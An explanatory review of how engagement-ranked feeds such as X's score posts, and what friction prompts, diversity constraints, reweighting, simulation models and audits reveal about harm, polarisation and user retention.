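# Friction and diversity measures in engagement-ranked feeds, and what they do to harm and retention

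## How engagement ranking works and where it can be slowed or changed

An engagement-ranked feed orders posts or videos by how the platform predicts the viewer will react to each one. Engagement means the reactions a platform records, such as likes, reposts, replies, clicks and watch time. Most large social and video platforms rank this way by default. The older alternative, the chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first, without predicting reactions.

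Platforms moved to ranking because users responded to it. Twitter (now X) reported in *Ranking Tweets with TensorFlow*, a 2019 post on the blog of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, that people had more conversations and were more likely to come back when the most relevant tweets were on top. Critics object that a system built to collect reactions may also favour whatever provokes them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) says they worry about identity-confirming, sensational and polarising content.

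Platforms and researchers have tried to reduce the harm from engagement ranking by slowing users down, forcing more variety into feeds, and changing what the ranking rewards. Evaluating any of these measures means asking which harms fell and how much platform use fell with them. That requires some knowledge of how the ranking works, which is easiest to get for X because the company has published its scoring formula.

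### From opening the app to a ranked feed

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) use the code that Twitter released in March 2023 to reconstruct how its "For You" tab selected posts. For each request, the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts. About half came from accounts the user followed, a share that X also gives in its notes to the code. The rest came from accounts the user didn't follow, found by services that look for communities of similar users and for links between people and posts. A simple statistical model, the Light Ranker, then narrowed the pool.

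The remaining posts went to a neural network called the Heavy Ranker. For each post, it used several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement to estimate how likely the user was to reply, repost, like, click on the author's profile, watch the video, or give negative feedback. A final layer combined these probabilities into a single score, and the feed ranked posts from highest score to lowest.

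X has since rebuilt most of this. The notes to xAI's *X algorithm*, the code for the newer system, describe two sources of posts, one for followed accounts and one for everybody else, and a single transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that makes all the predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, reports that for each request the system gathers a few thousand candidates, makes about sixty predictions for each candidate, keeps 50 posts and shows 35. It keeps 15 extra because safety checks run after the ranking and will remove some posts.

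The system also adjusts posts' scores and positions before displaying the feed. A post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75% of its score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. One post with few views by an author with a small audience can be raised to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Finally, the system separates posts that are too similar.

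The models learn which posts to show each person from records of how people reacted to earlier posts or scrolled past them. Nobody at the company writes rules for what a given person should see. Each new reaction is added to the records and shapes later predictions. The records show what people did but not why, so a furious reply and a grateful one are both recorded as replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study which found that X's feed treats outrage as interest, the mistake one would expect from a system that learns this way.

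### The score

The layer that produces the single number does very simple arithmetic. It multiplies each predicted probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

S = Σ (w × p)

The probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. Li and Gao point out that a platform can easily change these weights. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter's 2023 release was the first time a major platform had published such a formula. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* also lists 12.0 for a click through to a profile.

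Take two invented posts and those three weights.

| Reaction | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.02 | 0.270 |
| Score | | | 0.335 | | 0.305 |

Post A ranks first because of its likes and reposts, although B is twice as likely to draw a reply and a reply carries by far the largest weight. Because the score is a sum, any reaction can replace any other at a fixed rate (here, 27 likes for one reply). Li and Gao argue that this favours posts that mainly attract quick reactions.

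X released its system a second time on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), with a new prediction model but still using a weighted sum. The working weights followed in August, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The weight for a reply had dropped from 13.5 to 5.0, while a repost stayed at 1.0 and a like at 0.5. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists the other positive weights: 20 for copying a post's link to pass it on, 5 for a quote or a share by direct message, and 4 for following the author. The negative weights are larger in magnitude: −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −31.2 for a block, −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report.

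With the August weights Post A scores 0.25 and Post B 0.135, so the post with more replies in prospect falls further behind.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, as X explained in a comment it added to the code the day after the release. Social Media Today wrongly described them as "points per action", and a mistaken claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, and a rare event needs a large weight to affect the sum at all. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that a particular viewer will report Post A, the post's score for that viewer falls by 0.234, almost to zero. The formula subtracts nothing for reports that other people have already made.

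The weights also change, so any weight quoted from X is accurate for only a few weeks. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each code release with the help of an AI model, posted a thread titled *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* in late November or early December 2026. He reports that a like is now weighted at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, and that X has increased the "not interested" weight four times since August. Mick is a weak source for anything subtle, but these weights are constants in a public file.

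Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts made to anger people, because angry replies caused people to see more such posts. To reduce ragebait, X had given the predictor what he called a 15x boost for friends' posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the normal weight of 5 when two people follow each other, so a predicted reply to an original post counts 20, four times the normal weight. Bier says ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, but the reporter for Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) had not noticed a drop.

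Published code can settle only some questions about ranking. Solomon Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the 2023 release "highly redacted, incomplete", and outsiders still cannot confirm that the public version is the one running. The code also doesn't show how much a higher score increases a post's reach. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that their reach could have grown by less or more than that. Reach depends on the whole feedback loop between users and ranking, so only an experiment can measure it.

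### Where an intervention can act

An intervention can enter this loop at six points.

| Where it acts | What it might look like | Friction? |
|---|---|---|
| Before posting | A message asks the user to reconsider a reply that looks abusive | Yes |
| Before sharing | A message asks whether the user has read the article | Yes |
| How far a message can travel | An app caps the number of chats that can receive a forwarded message | Yes |
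| Continued scrolling | A pause, a daily time limit, or videos that no longer start by themselves | Yes |
| Variety of the feed | A rule stops the feed from filling with near-identical items | No |
| The score | New weights, new predictions, or a penalty for hostile posts | No |

Friction, strictly speaking, is a deliberate extra step, delay or limit that makes an action harder. Only the first four measures fit this definition. Friction makes users do something or prevents them from doing something, whereas a more varied feed or new ranking weights require no action from users, who may never notice the change. People often use "friction" for all of these measures, which makes the evidence harder to interpret, because we can learn very little about ranking weights from a finding about pop-up messages.

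Friction measures vary in how much they restrict users. The messages in the first two rows are prompts that appear before an action goes through, and users can dismiss them. Users can't dismiss a cap on forwarding, so a cap would probably have a larger effect and annoy more people who were doing nothing wrong.

Friction can reorder a feed without changing the ranking weights. In the earlier example of two posts scored with the 2023 weights, if a prompt before sharing halves the number of reposts and the model relearns its predictions from the new behaviour, Post A's repost probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and its score to 0.285. Post B's repost probability falls from 0.01 to 0.005 and its score to 0.300. Post B now ranks first because Post A's score depended more on reposts.

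Friction is hard to test on a small share of users. If a platform shows 1% of its users a prompt that reduces reposting, the ranking model still learns from the other 99%, and the feed order barely changes. The followers of that 1% also see fewer reposts, even though they never saw the prompt themselves. Comparing treated with untreated users misses this effect on people outside the treated group, which is called a spillover.

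A diversity constraint is a rule or a term in the ranking that keeps a feed from filling with items that are too similar. The platform applies it after predicting engagement with each post. X uses a small one, which lowers the scores of an author's second and third posts. Such a constraint passes over some higher-scoring posts by design, so a platform that adopts it accepts slightly less predicted engagement today in the hope of something it values more.

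Changes to the score have the widest range. Bier's boost altered one weight. Mick describes a larger change, in which X labels posts that fish for replies and leaves predicted replies out of their score, although a switch is missing from the public code and the rule may not be live. Researchers have gone further and replaced engagement as the basis for ranking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an experiment with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, tested ranking by what people said they wanted to see. Returning to a chronological feed removes the score entirely. Academics without access to a platform usually rerank, which means they reorder the posts the platform has already selected, sometimes adding or removing a few.

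### What studies measure

People often confuse three measures of use. Engagement counts reactions. Active time is the number of minutes per day that a person uses the platform. Retention is whether people keep coming back over weeks or months.

Engagement, time spent and retention can easily change independently of one another. For example, a prompt before sharing might talk someone who reposts four things a day out of one of them. Their reposts would fall by a quarter, but they would still spend half an hour a day on the app and open it the next morning. A scrolling break might instead cut their time to twenty minutes without changing how many reactions they leave per minute. Twitter's 2019 statement did not separate engagement ("more conversations") from retention ("more likely to come back"). Ranking may well have raised both, but evidence that it raised engagement is not evidence that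 it raised retention.

The most troublesome changes raise engagement at first but drive people away months later. Promoting hostile posts could plausibly do this, and it would look like a success in a two-week test. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that users take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform, which is longer than many experiments run. For outside researchers, study dropout is also a poor measure of retention, because participants can quit a study, for instance by removing a browser extension, and keep using the platform.

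Active time and retention matter more than likes for measuring commercial cost, because advertisers pay for attention. A fall in reposts after a prompt designed to reduce them is the intended effect and hardly a loss.

On the side of harm, studies mostly use five outcomes.

Studies usually measure exposure to misinformation by counting posts that link to unreliable sources, because no one can check every claim. These posts are usually called low-credibility content. Li and Gao matched links against lists of unreliable and mainstream news sites and could label only 2.2% of their 40 million election posts. Nine in ten posts had no link, so this method missed any false claims in them.

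Researchers count the toxic posts people see using software that rates text for insults, threats and similar content. The best-known tool is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. These counts respond directly to changes in the feed, and a ranking that demotes posts Perspective rates as toxic will almost certainly show fewer of them. Surveys are needed to learn whether that benefits anyone.

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees.

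Researchers measure well-being with questionnaires about mood or life satisfaction. They measure excessive use by recorded minutes or by questions about losing control of one's time. A drop in active time is a benefit in a study of excessive use but a drawback in a study of misinformation, so anyone interpreting a change in minutes has to decide which it is.

Because the surveys use different scales, researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ on an outcome. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Effects in this field tend to be far smaller. Stray and colleagues altered the feeds of volunteers on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months and reduced their index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, a shift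 of about one percentile point for an average person.

The same experiment's effect looks larger when expressed in degrees. The thermometer gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees. In the United States it has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, or roughly 20 seconds in each case.

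An effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations is hard to detect. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 17,000 people in each to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. Stray and colleagues had 9,386 people in total and used surveys taken before the change to remove some of the noise. A smaller study that finds no effect on polarisation may have ruled out a large effect but not one of this size.

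## What models and simulations predict

Experiments large enough to detect such small effects are expensive, and outsiders can rarely run them on a live platform, so researchers also build models. They set rules for how users react and how the ranking responds, then work out what happens when one rule changes. The results depend entirely on these rules, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the findings.

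### Why longer sessions can leave users worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform could serve its users badly even if it cared only about making them happy, not about profit. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away.

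In their model, a person views items one after another. Some items trigger an impulse to view the next one, and the person moves on without thinking. After any other item, the person considers whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the person on reflection.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the person still wants more.
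- *p* is the probability that an item triggers the impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. During the first, the person wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. The second phase starts when the person has had enough, and it continues for as long as impulse carries them along. It lasts p/(1−p) items on average, and each one costs them W. Adding the phases together gives:

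Session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Benefit to the user = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Someone who expects a negative benefit never opens the app. Here is what the formulas give when v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| People want more of it | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
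| Slightly harder still | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Sessions rise from 5 items to 6 in both the second and third rows, but one change helped the user and the other harmed them. A platform that records only session length can't tell the two apart. If it keeps making the content harder to put down, sessions double in length and then the user leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only *p* changes, engagement peaks exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero.

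In another version of the model, the most compulsive items are also more valuable, and the user's benefit at first grows with session length. The model assumes that people correctly judge how much a visit will benefit them. People who overestimate the benefit would keep returning to sessions that leave them worse off, and the platform would get no warning.

The same arithmetic gives a good theoretical reason to add friction. If a pause after every item always gave people a chance to reconsider, *p* would fall to 0. The 10-item session in the table would shrink to 5 items, its benefit would rise from 0 to 5, and the user who quit would have a reason to come back. The platform would lose active time but gain retention. This calculation ignores the annoyance a real pause would cause people who did want the next item.

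### Extreme users and the ranking loop

The compulsive items in that model could be any kind of content, such as cat videos, and need not involve politics or anger. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio explain how a popularity ranking could favour extreme posts even if nobody set out to promote them.

Users in the model want to know about some uncertain fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their initial views and the claims in news items both follow bell curves centred on the truth, so roughly accurate items are the most common. Before clicking, users can see only which side an item takes. Most prefer their own side, and all are more likely to click on items near the top. After clicking, they may "highlight" (like or share) the item, but only if its claim is within half a standard deviation of their own view.

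The crucial assumption is that people with extreme views highlight more. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability of highlighting such items is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39% for someone one standard deviation away, and 86% at two standard deviations.

The platform ranks items by points. A click earns 1 point and a click followed by a highlight earns 1 + η, where η is the extra weight on highlights. If η is zero, clicks cluster around the truth, because most items are there. As η rises, the items that extreme users highlight move up the ranking, and everybody then clicks on them more because they are near the top. Eventually the clicks form two humps, one on each side of the truth.

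In one illustration, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. The distance between what the two sides read, which is what Germano and colleagues mean by polarisation, grew from 1.8 to 2.8. They do not model how warmly the sides feel towards each other. Engagement also rose, so a company paid for engagement would choose a high η. An η of 100 makes one like worth a hundred clicks, so these results show the direction of the effect but little about its size on a real platform.

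If extreme users are no more active than anyone else, a higher η still raises engagement but now reduces misinformation and polarisation, presumably because moderates are the largest group and supply most of the highlights. To support their assumption that extreme users are more active, Germano and colleagues cite Bakshy and colleagues' 2015 study of over 10 million American Facebook users, in which shares of political news were concentrated at the two ideological ends, while shares of sport and entertainment were not. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about heavy weights on likes and shares for political news, but not for sport or entertainment.

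Germano and colleagues propose a tax on each highlight, which would make a lower η more profitable. They also compare their predictions with survey data from before and after Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which they treat as a real-world increase in η.

### When likes stand in for replies

Li and Gao blame the additive score, in which likes and reposts can make up for missing replies. They classify likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. They argue that low-credibility posts rely more on quick reactions.

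Researchers rebuilt Twitter's 2023 ranking and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election. Their version predicted four reactions from 18 facts about the post, its author and the time of day, far fewer than the original used. The simulation gave each post exposure in proportion to its ranking score. Among posts with a credibility label, low-credibility posts received 22.1% of the exposure, close to the 20.6% they received on the real platform.

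On the real platform, low-credibility posts averaged a third as many views as mainstream news posts. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up a smaller share of the replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts (33.0%) than on mainstream ones (46.4%).

Changing the ranking weights hardly helped in Li and Gao's simulation. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 74.3% moved exposure towards low-credibility posts. Counting only replies and quotes produced 6.9% of the improvement that their preferred rule achieved. The best set produced 74.6%, but it ranked posts on predicted quotes alone, which no platform is likely to do. X's August 2026 weights made no detectable difference.

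Their preferred rule multiplies a post's whole score by a number between 0 and 1:

Multiplier = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R − θ)/s))

*R* is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ (theta) is the threshold, and *s* sets how sharply the multiplier changes around it. A post at the threshold keeps half its score, and one far below it keeps almost none, however many likes it is expected to get.

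The two invented posts from earlier show the effect. Their scores are about a tenth of those in the simulation, so a threshold of 0.20 and an *s* of 0.05 for these posts correspond to 2 and 0.5 in the simulation.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.335 | 0.305 |
| Part from replies | 0.135 | 0.270 |
| Multiplier | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| New score | 0.072 | 0.245 |

Post B overtakes Post A by a wide margin. But any change in the weights would require a new threshold. With the August reply weight of 5.0, the reply parts drop to 0.05 and 0.10, and both posts fall below a threshold of 0.20.

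In the simulation, a threshold of 2 cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 8.1% and raised mainstream posts' share by 6.4%. Together these figures imply that the low-credibility share fell from about 44% to just over 40%. A threshold of 1 cut it by 5.0%. These shifts are modest, and Li and Gao's control experiment suggests that missing replies explain only part of them. They tried a similar threshold on predicted likes and reposts, which should have no effect if a lack of replies is the problem. The reply threshold had moved the gap between the average low-credibility post and the average mainstream post by 38 views, in a simulation where a typical post got about 100. The like-and-repost threshold moved it by 12 fewer views, which would be about two-thirds of the effect. Much of the benefit seems to come from having any threshold at all, because mainstream posts have higher predicted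 engagement overall.

Li and Gao also report no loss of engagement, with predicted engagement per view rising by 37% at a threshold of 2. But this figure comes from the same predictions that produced the ranking, and the rule moves exposure towards posts with higher predictions, so an increase is almost guaranteed. The simulation also didn't allow for users getting bored or changing their habits.

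They also argue that the threshold barely changes the top of the feed, since the same posts make up the top 10% with or without it. This is also a reason to doubt the benefit, because X shows a user only about 35 of a few thousand candidate posts, or roughly the top 1%. If the threshold mostly reorders the middle of the list, many readers might never notice it. Li and Gao find a benefit because their simulation also gives middling posts some of the exposure.

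### Are replies thoughtful?

The rule also depends on replies being a sign of quality. Li and Gao reason that a reply takes reading and writing while a like takes one click, but an insult takes some writing too. X's former head of product blamed the reply predictor for ragebait, which is hard to reconcile with treating predicted replies as evidence of thought. Post B, with two predicted replies for every five predicted likes, could be a good question or an infuriating lie, and the threshold promotes it either way.

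In the election data, posts with angry or disgusted language drew slightly fewer replies relative to reposts than other posts did, but this difference was only about a tenth as large as the difference between authors with many followers and authors with few. Large and paying accounts drew the most replies relative to reposts, so a reply threshold might mainly help people who are already prominent.

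Li and Gao also found that the rule does not demote false claims more than other posts. Among 400 posts rated by a language model, the threshold pushed the misleading ones down slightly less than the others. They also looked at 851 posts with Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X, nearly all of which called the post misleading. These posts relied less on likes and reposts than similar posts without notes. People may well reply to false claims to argue with them. Adding a small penalty from a text classifier did push misleading posts down, but Li and Gao trained that classifier on only 400 examples and present it as a proof of concept.

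The threshold could therefore reduce links to unreliable websites while promoting posts that start fights. The simulation does not measure toxicity, so it cannot show whether the benefit would outweigh the harm.

### Friction in a simulated network

Friction acts on users before the ranking does. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) simulates a network of 1,000 users, each of whom sees the 15 latest posts from the accounts they follow. On each turn, a user either writes a new post or shares one from the feed, with equal probability. Every post has one score for quality and another for how engaging it is, drawn independently, with low values more common than high ones. When a user shares, the chance of choosing a given post is proportional to how engaging it is.

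Friction stops an attempted share with probability *f*, either because the user reconsiders or because they fail a quiz. In the version with learning, a user who has seen a prompt chooses by quality with probability *ℓ* on each later turn.

Without learning, friction reduced the number of posts and left their average quality unchanged. This follows from the model's rules, under which the prompt blocks good and bad posts equally often and an engaging post is no more likely than a dull one to be bad.

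When friction was combined with learning, a small amount raised average quality substantially. At an *f* of 0.1, which blocks one action in twenty, quality rose to about 0.41 when users applied the lesson half the time and to 0.47 when they always did. The second figure is more than a third above the level without friction. Raising *f* further did not improve quality any more, because the prompts increasingly stopped people who had already learned to choose well.

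Both results depend heavily on how Jahn and colleagues set up the model. Real prompts might make people drop doubtful posts more often than sound ones, which would raise quality even if nobody learned anything. The model excludes this effect by assumption. It also makes learning permanent after a single prompt, which is why a little friction has a large effect. If one action in twenty is blocked, a user who acts a hundred times has a 99% chance of having met a prompt.

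The simulated feed is also chronological, so the model leaves out how a prompt can change the order of posts in an engagement-ranked feed. Jahn and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and propose a field experiment with quizzes about a platform's rules.

### Prompts compared with changes to the feed

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) puts prompts and feed changes into the same model. It uses Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022 on how several thousand very active users reposted 75 to 90 news outlets and politicians. For each month, the model estimates which accounts' posts a user saw and then how likely the user was to repost them. In 54 of 55 months, it described the next month's reposts better than repeating the previous month's did. The exception was March 2020, when Italy went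 into lockdown.

They simulated four changes:

- Prebunking shows people short videos about common manipulation techniques.
- Accuracy prompts ask people to think about whether something is true before they share it.
- A chronological feed, in this model, shows only accounts that the user reposted the month before, in proportion to how much those accounts post.
- A redesigned recommender relies less on the tastes of similar users and gives less of an advantage to accounts that post a lot.

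The table shows the average effects if every user received the change. Pisani and colleagues measure diversity as a fraction of all accounts, but the table gives it as a number of accounts. Separation is a network measure of how far the accounts fall into groups with different audiences.

| Change | Reposts per user per month | Accounts sharing a user's attention | Separation of audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
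| Prebunking | −1.6 | −0.1 | no clear change |
| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 | −0.02 | no clear change |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +1 | −0.11 |
| Redesigned recommender | +3.8 | +0.1 | −0.01 |

The chronological feed improved diversity and separation the most, but it reduced reposts by 1.5 per user. Users in the data averaged between 11 and 52 reposts a month, so the loss is between 3% and 13%. In about a third of months, reposts rose instead. The redesigned recommender avoided this loss but produced only about a tenth of the improvement in diversity and separation. Pisani and colleagues conclude that changing what people see improves the structure of the debate more than changing how they respond to it.

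That comparison is a little unfair because Pisani and colleagues judged the prompts on whether audiences mixed more, but the prompts were designed to reduce the sharing of misinformation. The model assumes that they do reduce it, by an amount taken from earlier experiments (about 10% for accuracy prompts). The two prompts also affected only untrustworthy sources, which were 99 of the 583 accounts in the full dataset, while the feed changes affected all accounts.

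The loss from the chronological feed is also uncertain, because the model assumes that people keep viewing as many posts as before. If they found the feed dull and closed the app sooner, the loss would be larger. Simulated users can never start reposting a new account, so the gain in diversity comes entirely from spreading their attention more evenly over accounts they had already reposted.

### What the models hold fixed

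In Jahn and colleagues' model, users respond to their hundredth prompt exactly as they did to their second, and Pisani and colleagues assume that a prompt works for a whole month. Real people may learn to dismiss a familiar message without reading it. Measuring how quickly they do so would require experiments that show the same people the same prompt many times.

Creators don't adapt in these models either. Germano and colleagues hold the supply of news items fixed, Pisani and colleagues leave every account's posting unchanged, and Li and Gao reorder posts that people wrote under the old ranking. A reply threshold would give creators a reason to write whatever gets replies. If Mick is right that X now labels posts that fish for replies, some creators already do this. Li and Gao expect replies to be harder to fake than likes because they take effort to write, but a language model can now write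 them in bulk.

Four of the five models keep the same users on the platform throughout. Kleinberg and colleagues' model lets users leave, and when they leave depends on how much they value the content on reflection, which a platform cannot observe. Li and Gao predict no loss of engagement, but they measure engagement as reactions per view, so a platform that adopted their threshold would still have to wait some months to learn whether its users kept coming back.

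## What audits show that feeds amplify

Audits test whether real engagement-ranked feeds favour extreme or hostile posts. Models can only show how this might happen. In an audit, researchers record the posts a ranking algorithm shows people, compare them with what those people would have seen under a simpler rule, and classify the posts to see which kinds the algorithm favours.

Audits have tested two claims that people often confuse. One is that feeds amplify hostile or extreme content. The other is that they amplify agreeable content and so enclose users in a "filter bubble" of opinions they already hold. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, because a feed that kept showing people infuriating posts by their political opponents would amplify hostility while exposing them to opinions they don't hold.

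### How an audit works

Outside researchers often ask volunteers to install a browser extension that copies their feeds. Others create automated accounts (bots, or "sock puppets") and record what the platform recommends to them. Platform staff have a better option, because they can assign users at random to a ranked or a chronological feed. They can then calculate amplification for any set of posts:

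Amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who see the posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who see them) − 1

If 15% of people with ranked feeds see a party's posts and 10% of people with chronological feeds do, the amplification is 50%.

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, use a version of the amplification measure that can be calculated for a single person's feed. Suppose the accounts someone follows publish 1,000 posts and the feed displays 100 of them, or one in ten. If a particular group of those accounts published 50 of the posts and the feed displayed 10 of those, or one in five, the group's amplification is 100%, because its posts were displayed at twice the overall rate.

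Both formulas depend on the baseline, and no baseline is neutral. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often and posts published just before the user opened the app. Past ranking has also shaped it, because people follow accounts they found through the ranked feed, and authors learn to write posts that rank well. An audit therefore measures what the algorithm adds on a given day but misses its earlier effects on whom people follow and what they post.

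The two feeds on X also draw on different posts, since "For You" includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A simple comparison therefore mixes the effect of reordering posts with the effect of adding posts from those accounts. Collecting the feeds can also distort the comparison. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), each automated account browsed both feeds, so its activity in one could have changed what appeared in the other.

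### Angry and hostile posts

The clearest numbers on hostile posts come from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), the study of 806 Twitter users mentioned earlier. Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They collected 1,730 usable responses in four waves from 11 to 27 February 2023, and people could take part once in each wave.

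A browser extension copied the posts at the top of each participant's ranked feed while an overlay hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers asked Twitter's data service for the newest posts from the accounts the participant followed. They kept the first ten posts from each feed, and on average 2.35 appeared in both. Participants then rated the posts from both feeds, mixed in random order.

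The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one.

| Participants' ratings | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
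| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

The standard deviations here mostly measure how much one person's chronological feed differs from another's. They can't be compared with the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found for polarisation, which is based on differences between people's attitudes. According to the preprint, about 8.5% of posts in the chronological feed expressed hostility towards the other side, against 11.6% in the ranked feed. That is a relative increase of more than a third, but an absolute increase of one hostile post in every 32.

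Anger stood out most among political posts. In the ranked feed, 62% of them expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The researchers found the same pattern when the language model GPT-4 labeled the posts instead of the participants, so the result doesn't depend on participants being overly sensitive about politics.

Milli and colleagues found that readers reported more happiness with the ranked feed, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. They had expected the feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms choose rankings that bring people back.

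The ranked feed slightly worsened readers' opinion of the other side, by about 0.04 of a point per post on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better", counting non-political posts as having no effect. Participants answered straight after reading, so the study can't show how long the effect lasted. They also had to consider every post, while ordinary users scroll past many. About 77% of the sample leaned left, but the effect appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning participants.

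### What people said they wanted to see

Participants also said whether they wanted to be shown posts like each one. Overall, they rated posts in the ranked feed 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. They still wanted most of the political posts that the algorithm picked. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, political posts averaged 0.47 in the ranked feed and 0.52 in the chronological feed.

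In Twitter's internal tests, the ranked feed had increased time spent on the platform. Milli and colleagues conclude that the feed catered to users' behavior better than to their stated preferences, at least for politics. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which longer sessions can leave users worse off. But people might also have stayed longer for the non-political posts. The survey can't separate these explanations because it didn't record how long anyone spent on each post.

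The researchers then built a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed was less partisan mainly because it showed fewer posts from political opponents. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

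Ranking posts by what people say they want could therefore make a feed both calmer and more one-sided. When a reader rated several posts equally, the researchers tried ranking the ones without hostility towards the other side first. This greatly reduced hostile posts without adding more posts from the reader's own side. However, the pool of posts was tiny, and engagement ranking had chosen about half of it. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that readers would welcome. It would also have to predict readers' answers, which the researchers already had.

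### Which politicians and accounts gained

The largest audit of Twitter came from inside the company. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared that group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random sample of users who had ranked feeds. The study measured who saw posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020.

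Ranking amplified every major party, some by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was not significant.

Yet individual politicians on the right did not gain significantly more than those on the left. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees. Suppose ranking doubles the audiences of two politicians in the same party from 100 people each to 200. The party's reach rises from 200 to 400 if the two still reach different people, but stays at 200 if they now reach the same people.

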